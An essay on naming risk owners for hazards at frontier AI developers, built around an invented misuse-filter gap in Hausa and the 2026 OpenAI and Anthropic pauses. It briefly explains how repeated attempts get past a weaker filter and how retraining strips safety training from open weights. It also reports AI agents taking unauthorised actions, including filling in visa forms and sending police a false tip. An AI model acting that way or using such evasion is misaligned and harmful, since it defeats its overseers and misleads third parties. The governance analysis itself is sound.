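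The company's risk tolerance, the model's capability and the quality of the safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. An owner who wants to release a more capable model with the same filter therefore has to get someone to tolerate more risk. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to link test scores numerically to real harm, so the 95% limit will be partly a matter of judgement for some time.

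The paper recommends that all employees be able to look up the status of each risk. The tester who found the Hausa gap could then check whether anyone was fixing it. A developer might reasonably hide some details, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would be useful to a thief.

The suggested fields don't include who may accept the residual risk, what evidence would close the entry or what happens if the plan is delayed. The paper recommends clear rules for go/no-go decisions and a fast way to escalate changes in risk, but an employee reading one entry wouldn't know how those applied to it. It would be better to include this information in each entry.

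### A worked log entry

In this invented example, a developer plans to release its chat app on 5 June. Its filter must stop at least 95% of dangerous test requests in each language. On 2 June, a tester reports that the filter stops 97 of 100 requests in English but only 80 of 100 in Hausa.

The gap is worse than it looks, because attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who sends ten different versions of a request has an 89% chance of getting at least one past the filter in Hausa. With a filter that catches 95%, the chance would be 40%. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, the figures fall to 49% and 14%. (In practice a suspended attacker can open another account, and one who finds wording that works can reuse it.)

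| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-112: the misuse filter misses too many requests for malicious software in Hausa |
| Status | Open since 2 June |
| Risk owner | Head of product, Joan Pritchard, in post since 11 January |
| Action owners | Yusuf Garba retrains the filter; Emma Lisle commissions new test requests |
| Risk level | High without safeguards; Medium with the filter at 80%; the agreed limit is Low |
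| Risk indicator | The model completes 42% of a set of hacking tasks. Above 30%, the filter must catch 95% in every language |
| Control indicator | The filter catches 80% in Hausa |
| Claims affected | The filter works in every language; the company suspends persistent attackers in time |
| Interim restriction | The app declines Hausa requests to write or change computer code |
| Deadline | 16 June, 14 days after the entry opened |
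| Evidence needed to close | The filter stops at least 380 of 400 new requests by Hausa speakers who had no part in its training, and still stops 95% in English. A reviewer from outside the product and safeguards teams runs the tests |
| If the deadline passes | The app stops answering in Hausa that evening, and the entry goes to the release committee the next working day. Only the committee can extend the deadline |
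| Accepting authority | Release committee |

The closing test uses 400 requests because a weak filter could too easily pass a test of 100 by luck. A filter that catches 92% on average would stop at least 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time, but at least 380 out of 400 less than 2% of the time. A filter that catches 97% on average would pass the larger test about 99% of the time, so the engineers should aim somewhat above the limit. The requests also have to be new, because otherwise Garba could train the filter on the same requests used to test it.

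The interim restriction has weaknesses. It depends on software that recognises Hausa, including messages that mix Hausa with English, and somebody has to test that software before 5 June. It wouldn't stop a fraudster who wants a convincing fake email from a bank, since that request involves no code. It is also unfair to Hausa-speaking programmers, who lose a useful tool because the developer didn't prepare properly, and that unfairness is a good reason for a short deadline.

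The line about a missed deadline is probably the most important one in the table. It means the restriction tightens unless someone senior decides otherwise and records that decision. Without that line, Pritchard would face an awkward meeting on 17 June and the app would run as before.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default that OpenAI uses on a much shorter timescale. If OpenAI's monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default favours caution, but three teams share the duty, so it would help to decide in advance which person on call must pause the activity.

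### Three ways to decide

The release committee meets on 4 June with this entry in front of it.

The committee could refuse the release and reconsider when H-112 closes. This follows most directly from Campos and colleagues, who would have a company pause development if a safeguard can't reach its required level. A refusal is simple and leaves little to argue about. But a company whose app supports sixty languages might always have one below 95%, and if each language can block a release, staff will be tempted to test fewer of them.

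The committee could approve with conditions: "Release approved for 5 June if the restriction on Hausa code requests passes its test by noon that day. The company will suspend accounts after three blocked requests. If H-112 is still open on 16 June, the app will stop answering in Hausa." This seems the most sensible choice, since the restriction removes much of the risk and most users won't notice it. The restriction and the filter together may even satisfy the 95% rule, but the committee would need to see a test showing that they stop 95 of 100 Hausa requests. Each condition also needs to be something a person can check on a particular day. "The team will continue to improve Hausa coverage" is not a condition, because nobody could show that the team had broken it.

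Or the committee could accept the residual risk: "The committee accepts a catch rate of 80% in Hausa until 1 September." This would suspend the 95% limit for Hausa for three months, so the committee would be tolerating more risk than the company agreed to. It should do this only if it has the authority to change the limit, and it should record the change explicitly. Under a rule like the US military's, where higher risks need more senior signatures, this decision would go to the chief executive or the board. The expiry date is essential because a temporary exception that nobody has to renew easily becomes permanent. Pritchard would remain the owner in the meantime and would have to watch for attackers switching to Hausa.

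Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that any override of a pause should identify who made it and record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. The reasons would also matter to outsiders, because developers don't apply comparable criteria when they accept risks, which Ziosi and colleagues treat as an open problem. Two companies could face the same 80% and reach opposite decisions, each with a plausible explanation.

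### Should the head of product or a safety officer own the risk?

The log entry follows the EU code's example and makes the head of product, Pritchard, the owner. Pritchard controls the launch and its budget, but the choice has the same drawback, because Pritchard gains if the app goes out on time. A safety officer would probably be quicker to admit that the deadline was slipping, but might have to ask Pritchard for the engineers.

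Campos and colleagues argue that someone who advises on a decision shouldn't also make it, because managers without an independent adviser are likely to give in to deadlines and performance targets. They would have senior managers own particular risks and make the decisions about them. A chief risk officer would run the risk management process, advise the managers and challenge them, but would be "importantly not a risk owner".

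In the worked example, it helps that the chief risk officer doesn't own the hazard. Suppose that on 16 June the filter catches 91% in Hausa. Pritchard argues that 91 is close to 95, and that cutting off Hausa completely would upset an important customer in Nigeria. If the officer owned the hazard, the missed deadline would be the officer's own, and the officer might be tempted to read 91 generously. An officer who doesn't own it can point out that the figure is below the limit.

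However, the officer in this design has no explicit power to enforce that limit. If Pritchard and the chief executive both want to keep the app running in Hausa, they can ignore the officer's advice. The board oversees senior management, but it might not hear about the disagreement until its next meeting. Under the paper's rule, development must stop when a safeguard falls short, but it isn't clear who would make the company obey.

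Campos and colleagues are right that the chief risk officer shouldn't be the owner, but the officer needs more than a right to object. The officer should control the closing test and decide whether the evidence meets the standard. If it doesn't, the restriction in the log should take effect unless the release committee overrules it in writing. This power is narrower than a general veto over products. An officer who had to approve every launch would soon share responsibility for every launch, and would then have the same reasons as the owner to defend it.

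The case for choosing a risk owner from the business side is weaker when the harm could be catastrophic. A head of product may know almost nothing about viruses, and one bad decision about biological weapons could matter more than a hundred bad decisions about Hausa. The company could reasonably make a senior biosecurity specialist the owner of such a risk, as long as it gave them their own engineers and budget, and the power to hold back a release. The chief risk officer would still have to be someone else.

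When risks arise during training, there may be no product yet. The head of research controls the training run and so is the natural owner of these risks, but has the same conflict of interest as a head of product.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer doesn't fit this division well, because under the July policy the officer still both oversees the safety policy and helps decide on releases. Anthropic partly compensates for this. Staff can report a breach of the policy to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. These measures should help against misconduct, but they do less to guard against an honest officer being too optimistic.

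Whoever has the authority to stop a release also needs the company to be able to afford the delay. Sharma suggests that the finance chief estimate the cost of a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, including continuing computing bills and the effect on waiting customers. This is one commentator's untested advice to investors, but it would be easy to try. If losing Hausa for three months would wreck the company's finances, the committee should know that on 4 June, because nobody will believe in a condition the company can't afford to enforce. Sharma also wants clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, and a plan for correcting the damage.

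### Two real decisions to hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier models in 2026. The public record contains a lot about what they stopped and why, but much less about who had the authority to decide.

#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI slowed the launch of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It also voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

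On 18 August, OpenAI confirmed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold because OpenAI wanted to train smaller models first and gather more evidence that they behaved as intended.

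OpenAI's announcement of the training pause uses "we" throughout and doesn't name a decision-maker. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. Altman has the final say over releases under the company's published framework, so he probably agreed to the pause. But OpenAI didn't identify a rule that required it to pause. It cited Astra's possible "Critical" rating and the Hugging Face attack as reasons, and added that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

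OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could also have forced a halt to a release. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can do so even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker (2026) describes this power in *As Anthropic Goes Public* but points out that having a legal right to intervene isn't the same as using it. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have been involved privately, but on the public record, management chose to restrain itself.

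#### Anthropic in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed two separate decisions on 30 November. One was to delay pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard.

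The other decision was a pause on the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the two decisions as one, but they have different causes and may end at different times. Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers, which do the same job as the filter in the example, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Its leaders faced roughly the same question as the committee with the Hausa gap, on a much larger scale, and refused the release. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.

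Anthropic's policy has clearer rules on authority than OpenAI's announcement, but most of them cover decisions to go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide together, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the existing risk from other companies' models. Stopping is simpler because Anthropic (2026) clarified in its April update that it can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

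This imbalance is sensible because stopping a dangerous project should take fewer people than continuing it. But it means we can't tell from the policy who made the November decisions. Amodei probably had the authority to make both, but the published passages don't show whether the officer, the board or the Trust took part. Stokel-Walker also couldn't find a clear answer in the company's stock market prospectus about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Sharma points to the policy for the answer, but still wants to know how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust.

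#### Who decides when to start again?

Restarting is harder than stopping, and both companies were vague about what it would require. OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before its largest run but didn't publish how much. Anthropic might extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it didn't publish how it will measure that progress or what standard its classifiers have to reach. In a log entry, both companies would have filled in the interim restriction but left the evidence needed to close it almost blank, at least in public.

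Anthropic had been more precise in the summer. After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, the company paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before it could return to its old job. This is much closer to a good log entry, because the restriction ends when the team shows a result, not after a set number of weeks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argued about OpenAI's pause that it matters whether a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, not how long the delay lasts.

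It is also hard to know how much a company gives up by making these decisions. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors didn't punish it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out. However, Nolan also reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, which suggests the pause was real.

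The larger problem for a risk owner is that both companies acted at their own discretion. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what its competitors did, reasoning that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Axios, Anthropic maintained in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By 1 September it had paused some training anyway, and by the end of November it had delayed its next model.

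Each of these positions may have been reasonable when Anthropic took it, but an engineer with an open hazard can't plan around a pause that depends on what the chief executive thinks that month. A dated condition in a deployment approval is more dependable, because the chief executive would have to overrule it in writing.

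## Can one person own a hazard that no one fully controls?

One person can usually own a hazard that no one fully controls. The owner doesn't need control over every cause, only enough to keep the risk within its limit. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. The hard case is a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. Once other people have copied them, nobody at the developer can keep some of the worst risks within any limit.

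In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson lists what anyone needs to control a system: a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how it works, and information about its current state. The agreed limit gives a risk owner a goal. But with a general-purpose AI model, the owner may be unable to change the system, may not understand it, or may hear about problems late.

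### When every part works as intended

Leveson's central claim is that accidents can happen without anything breaking. At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as programmed. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. If each part had had an owner, every owner could truthfully have reported that their part worked.

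Something similar could happen with a chat app. Suppose the filter team lets vetted security researchers ask the model for malicious software, because they need samples to test defences. The monitoring team stops raising alerts about those researchers, whose requests were causing hundreds of false alarms. The accounts team lets users reset a forgotten password by email. Each decision is reasonable, and each safeguard meets its own target. But anyone who breaks into a researcher's email can now reset the password and get the model to write malicious software without triggering an alert. The hazard log has no entry for this, because none of the three owners has a problem to report.

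*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method based on Leveson's ideas to frontier models for this reason. Filters, output monitoring, identity checks and incident response could interact in ways that analysing each one alone would miss. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of safety tests in *Unsafe at any AUC*. A good benchmark score describes the model, but harm also depends on everything around it.

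Dividing work among owners can also create hazards where their duties meet. Leveson cites the researcher Leplat's example of a steelworks where a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage in the steel industry happened in areas where groups worked on the same thing, although these made up a small share of all areas. Shared work may also be harder, so the division of duties may not explain the whole difference. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer thought she was responsible for tracking aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the north thought she was tracking his area too.

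These cases are as much a reason to improve ownership as to reject it. A single owner for the signal would probably have got it repaired. The password problem is harder because nobody knew there was anything to own. It needs an owner for the whole system who looks for dangerous combinations and sets rules about them. At the chemical plant, the missing rule was that the computer must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. In the chat app, the rule might be that no account can have both a relaxed filter and relaxed monitoring.

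This owner should be a manager just above the teams involved. Leveson reports a suggestion that problems at a boundary between teams increase with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager, so the chief executive would be a poor choice to own every interaction. A head of product for the chat app might be close enough to the teams.

Even a good system owner will miss things, because ten safeguards can combine in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody will study all of them. A more realistic duty is to review each change to a safeguard with the owners of the safeguards that depend on it. Someone who knew about the relaxed filter would then have reviewed the monitoring team's decision to silence alerts. Some overlap between owners is also useful. According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations with strong safety records spread safety duties widely,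 let people cross-check each other's work and still make it clear who answers for each decision. Kroll and colleagues add that the overlap needs managing because it creates new coordination problems.

### Hazards that nobody knows how to fix

In most industries, risk owners have some idea of the hazard they own. Engineers know where a hydraulic line runs near a hot exhaust, for example, and why it might start a fire. Frontier AI is much less settled, according to Ziosi and colleagues. What a model can do depends on how people phrase their requests, which tools they connect and which other systems it works with, so a developer can't easily list its uses, let alone its misuses. Ziosi and colleagues also find little stable scientific consensus to draw on.

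Suppose the model in the earlier example encourages people to stop taking their medication in one in 2,000 long conversations. Nobody knows why, and retraining makes the behaviour disappear in tests but not in real use. The hazard's owner can't order a repair, because no engineer knows what to repair. It also isn't clear how far the hazard extends. The cause might be a general habit of agreeing with users, in which case the model may also be encouraging people to quit their jobs or cut off their families.

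High-pressure steam engines, which spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, were a hazard that no one fully controlled. Their boilers often exploded, and Leveson writes that attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers didn't fully understand what happened inside a boiler, including how pressure built up and what corrosion did. But an engine's owner could still run it at a lower pressure or shut it down without understanding corrosion.

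The owner of the medication hazard has similar options. They could stop the model from discussing prescriptions, limit the length of conversations, go back to the previous model or withdraw the app. The owner can do any of these without knowing the cause, so the log entry should describe what people can observe, such as "encourages users to stop prescribed medication", and leave the cause blank until someone finds it. If the cause turns out to be the model's tendency to agree with everybody, the system owner can open further entries.

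So owning a risk has to include the power to restrict or withdraw the model. This is the best answer to the objection, but without a known cause, the owner can't tell how much restriction is enough. For example, a block on drug names would miss someone who writes "my tablets", so the owner will have to restrict more than necessary, and people who were getting good medical information will lose it.

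Few companies will let one manager withdraw their main product. A reasonable compromise is to let the risk owner impose restrictions immediately and have a designated executive decide on withdrawal within a day or two. Kroll and colleagues point out that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

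The power to restrict is also useless if the owner doesn't know that anything is wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that the company didn't tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in old logs.

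An owner can also underestimate a risk because nothing has gone wrong recently. Leveson (2011) warns in *Engineering a Safer World* that people lower their estimate of a risk as time passes without an accident, although the risk has probably not changed. Restrictions on a hazard that nobody understands should therefore stay until someone produces evidence for lifting them.

### Who can still act when other people run the model?

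Often the developer isn't the only company involved. Suppose a developer trains a model, a cloud company hosts it, and a small firm uses it to build an app that helps pharmacists check prescriptions. How much each can do depends mainly on whether the weights are private or public:

| | Private weights | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filters requests, watches for abuse, corrects the model or withdraws it | Publishes warnings and a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it |
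| Hosting service | Checks who its customers are, monitors use, cuts off accounts | Does the same for its own customers and removes dangerous versions from its site, but can't reach copies elsewhere |
| Application builder | Limits what the app is for, adds checks, switches to another model | Does all of this and can also retrain the model, but then has to test its safety again |

When a model's weights are private, the company that controls a hazard can own it. The developer owns the model's tendency to misread doses, while the app builder owns the risk, which the developer can't see, that a busy pharmacist approves whatever appears on the screen. The European railway rule is a good precedent for hazards that cross from one company to another, because the receiving company has to agree before it becomes responsible.

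Retraining can move responsibility too. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), EU guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The app builder is unlikely to reach that threshold by teaching a model the names of medicines. But ordinary retraining like this can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so the builder still needs an owner for that hazard.

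#### Why nobody can recall public weights

Model weights are files, and a copy works without any contact with the developer, so the developer can't suspend a user's access or shut the model down. Tse and colleagues note that a company can release a private model's weights later but can't withdraw them afterward. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

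Publishing the weights would make the log entry about Hausa almost irrelevant. The misuse filter is a separate program, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out, in every language. The safety training inside the weights would remain, but training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Retraining the largest models still takes expensive hardware and expertise, which limits who can do this, but a single capable team can publish its altered version for everyone else to download.

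An owner's real power therefore comes before release. Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can recover knowledge that the model never had, though a user can still supply it with a dangerous document. They also recommend that developers attack their own model by retraining it and judge the risk by the worst version that results. The release committee should assess the model with its safeguards removed, because a capability that would be acceptable behind a filter may be unacceptable in public weights.

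The developer can also release in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's own service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. An owner can still stop the release at any point before the weights are published. The framework's account of this release doesn't identify who could have stopped it.

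After the weights are public, the developer's risk owner still has tasks such as tracking altered versions on public sites, warning users and offering corrections. Tse and colleagues see hosting and distribution platforms as the main remaining place for controls, but acknowledge that restrictions on a model's use don't reliably survive when somebody uploads a modified copy. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm.

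The railway rule can't settle this question, because an anonymous downloader has never agreed to take on a hazard. It would be more honest to record the risk as "uncontrolled since release", name the person who approved the release, and assign the remaining tasks to an action owner. Calling the action owner the risk owner would imply that they could keep the risk within a limit.

The framework omits loss of control from its list of risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. This seems too lax, because withdrawing a model is the main response to a hazard that nobody understands, and open release removes that option.

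### The owner as scapegoat

When a log names a risk owner, everyone also knows whom to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still put "human error"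 in their headlines, meaning error by the operators.

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, with negligent homicide. The driver may well have been at fault, but she hadn't chosen to disable the automatic braking.

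Elish doesn't think this always happens. In the Therac-25 case, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how common such scapegoating is.

The people in Elish's cases were operators close to the accident, whereas a risk owner is supposed to be a manager with a budget. Naming the manager could protect operators. If Uber had publicly named an executive as owner of the decision to disable automatic emergency braking, prosecutors and reporters would have had someone other than the operator to ask about. But if a company names a junior analyst with no budget, that analyst becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a hazard they couldn't control.

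#### Blame and silence

Scapegoating is unfair, and it makes hazards harder to find. Leveson writes that "blame is the enemy of safety" because people stop reporting incidents when they expect punishment. Before the oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, a confidential survey found workers who feared being fired over safety incidents. One was "petrified" of dropping anything from a height, even though the area below was closed off and nobody could be hurt. Many workers entered false data in the rig's safety tracking system, so the company had a distorted idea of how safe the rig was.

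A risk owner has similar reasons to keep quiet. Someone whose bonus depends on having few open hazards will be tempted to record fewer of them, or to change how the company measures them. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and then changed core assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling at a loss bonds that had fallen in value because rates rose.

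American aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects pilots and others from punishment when they report their own mistakes. The system's founders decided that learning from mistakes mattered more than punishing them. The evidence for this approach comes largely from accident investigations and the experience of people in the industry. It shows convincingly that fear can suppress reports, but not how much safer any particular protection makes an organisation.

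Hazards can also go unaddressed because people don't know whom to tell. In 2006 an airliner crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after taking off from the wrong runway while construction was changing the usual routes. Leveson reports that some maintenance workers had already been confused by the changes and feared an accident, but didn't know how to tell anyone who could do something about it. A named owner would have given them someone to report to.

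Owners should have power in proportion to what they answer for. Before Joan Pritchard accepts the Hausa hazard, the log should show which engineers she can use, how much money she can spend, and what she may switch off. If she asks for two more engineers and the finance chief refuses, the entry should record the refusal and the finance chief should answer for it. Pritchard should also be able to decline a hazard she has no means of controlling. This would cause some tedious arguments, but it is better to settle them before an accident.

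A company also needs to decide what it will judge owners on. Pritchard doesn't answer for every request that gets past the filter, so it is fair to judge her on whether she noticed the problem, reported it and used the powers she had. The company should penalize owners who hide bad test results, but not those who promptly report their own mistakes. Owners who have to explain themselves to a committee will still worry about what it might do.

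### Should the company answer instead?

Some people would rather not name an individual at all. Minard and Mellendorf (2026), consultants who advise companies on using AI, argue in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* that only shared accountability is workable. They write that a "name in a box does not equal a control," and they find that when a chatbot fails, the cause is usually a handoff that everyone thought was someone else's responsibility.

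They are right about that, but they are arguing against a single owner for all of a company's AI risk, which is quite different from naming an owner for each hazard. Their own advice is close to named ownership, since it includes assigning every handoff, naming who can act when something goes wrong, and deciding in advance who can stop what. The weakness is in how they divide the work. The business unit owns performance, the technology team owns testing and monitoring, the compliance team owns legal reviews, and the risk team keeps the register. The Hausa gap would concern at least three of these teams, and one of them would still have to be responsible for getting it closed.

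Strict liability puts the responsibility on the company as a whole. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many places if it hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. Similarly, a developer would have to pay for harm caused by its model, and no one would have to prove that the developer was careless. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) presents this as a way to shift risk from society to the companies that hope to profit.

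US politicians have proposed several ways to make developers more liable, though not all amount to strict liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

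Strict liability has an advantage over named ownership when many people contributed to a harm, because the victim doesn't have to work out which of forty employees made the mistake, and the company can't escape liability by firing one of them. But the victim still has to show that this developer's model caused the harm, which is difficult if it was an altered copy of public weights running on a stranger's computer. Some harms could also cost more than the developer can pay. Kahn adds that strict liability might discourage open-source AI and push developers into competing with their own customers, presumably because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the whole business itself.

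Liability also doesn't settle who inside the company should act. The threat of a $200 million claim gives a developer a good reason to fix the Hausa filter, but somebody still has to notice that it's broken, find the engineers and restrict the app in the meantime. Naming a risk owner complements liability by making this work someone's job.

Strict liability might lead companies to keep more honest hazard logs. If victims have to prove carelessness, a log showing that managers knew about a hazard for three months is strong evidence against the company. Leveson notes that some companies avoid standard safety practices because their lawyers think this will protect them in court. If the company has to pay whether or not it was careless, it gains less by keeping hazards off the record. Criminal penalties could have the opposite effect, particularly if prosecutors can charge individuals, because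 an owner might then hesitate to write anything down.

Naming a risk owner would conflict with holding the company liable only if it reduced what the company had to pay. A developer could then appoint a product manager as owner of a catastrophic risk and blame that manager after a disaster. Courts and regulators can prevent this by using the name in the log to identify who was supposed to act, while still making the company pay.

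## Does naming an owner improve follow-through?

Naming an owner probably does little by itself. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of hazards with and without a named owner, either at an AI developer or in another industry's hazard log. The nearest evidence is about doctors, bankers, programmers and hospital managers. The most rigorous of it comes from England, where giving older patients a named doctor made almost no measurable difference to their care. There are some signs that naming an owner works better alongside authority, deadlines and checks, but the studies rarely separate the effects of these measures.

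### A name and little else: English doctors

Patients in England register with a general practice and may see any of its general practitioners (GPs). From April 2014, practices had to give every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable GP. The health service hoped that older people would see the same doctor more often and stay out of hospital. The rule didn't guarantee patients an appointment with their named GP, so it resembled adding a name to a hazard log without giving that person any more time.

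The rule took effect everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected practices to use for comparison. Barker, Lloyd and Steventon (2016), in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, instead compared patients on either side of the rule's age limit of 75. Patients just above and just below that age are very similar, except that the older ones are much more likely to have a named GP. In the records of 255,469 patients at 200 practices, the share with a named GP jumped from 3.5% to 79.8% at age 75. If having a named GP affected care, care should also have changed abruptly at that age.

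Having a named GP didn't lead patients to see the same doctor more consistently. The main measure was the share of a patient's GP contacts that were with the doctor they saw most. The Health Foundation, the charity whose analysts ran the study, explains that a patient with five contacts, three of them with the same doctor, scores 0.6. The estimated effect of having a named GP on this score was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.02, which makes an improvement of more than about two percentage points unlikely. Patients also saw GPs about as often as before, and referrals and blood pressure tests didn't change. Cholesterol tests fell slightly, but the drop predated the policy.

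The study covered only nine months, and patients may need longer to learn that they have a named GP and start asking for that doctor. *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it. It used a different score, where 1 means always seeing the same doctor. The score fell from 0.434 to 0.403 for patients aged 75 and over, and from 0.422 to 0.397 for younger patients. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

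Emergency hospital admissions rose faster among the older patients, the opposite of what the policy was meant to achieve. Tammes and colleagues couldn't tell whether the named GPs contributed to this. People in their late seventies may have become ill faster than people in their late sixties. The comparison also got weaker in its second year, because practices then had to name GPs for younger patients too, although with a lighter role.

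The large change in who had a named doctor achieved so little because the main difference was that practices now told patients the name. Most practices' computers already listed each patient under a particular GP, and the listing often meant nothing in practice. Practices didn't have to choose the doctor who knew the patient best, and the doctor's workload and hours still determined who was free on the day.

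An AI developer could easily repeat all of this. If it filled an empty "owner" column in its hazard log with the names of its existing team leads, the log would look much better, but the work would probably continue as before. The leads were already nominally responsible for their teams' hazards, some would know little about the particular hazard assigned to them, and none would have any more time to work on it.

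In Sweden, practices can choose whether to register patients with a named GP. Ellegård, Anell and Kjellsson (2024), in *Enabling patient–physician continuity in Swedish primary care*, followed 66,063 patients for four years after their first chronic illness. Those with a named GP saw their usual doctor on 48% of visits, compared with 46% for the others, and the gap almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between the patients and between the practices. Both rates left plenty of room for improvement. Ellegård and colleagues suggest that practices without named GPs may have other routines that keep patients with the same doctor. Similarly, a safeguards team that reviews its open hazards every Monday may not need a named owner for each one.

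These studies are limited as evidence about hazards because seeing the same doctor isn't the same as getting a problem fixed. A named GP could have made sure that someone followed up a worrying test result without affecting any of these scores. The results suggest that naming someone doesn't change who does the work, but they are weaker evidence that it doesn't change whether the work gets done.

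### Names with consequences: British banks

Being named has much greater consequences under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

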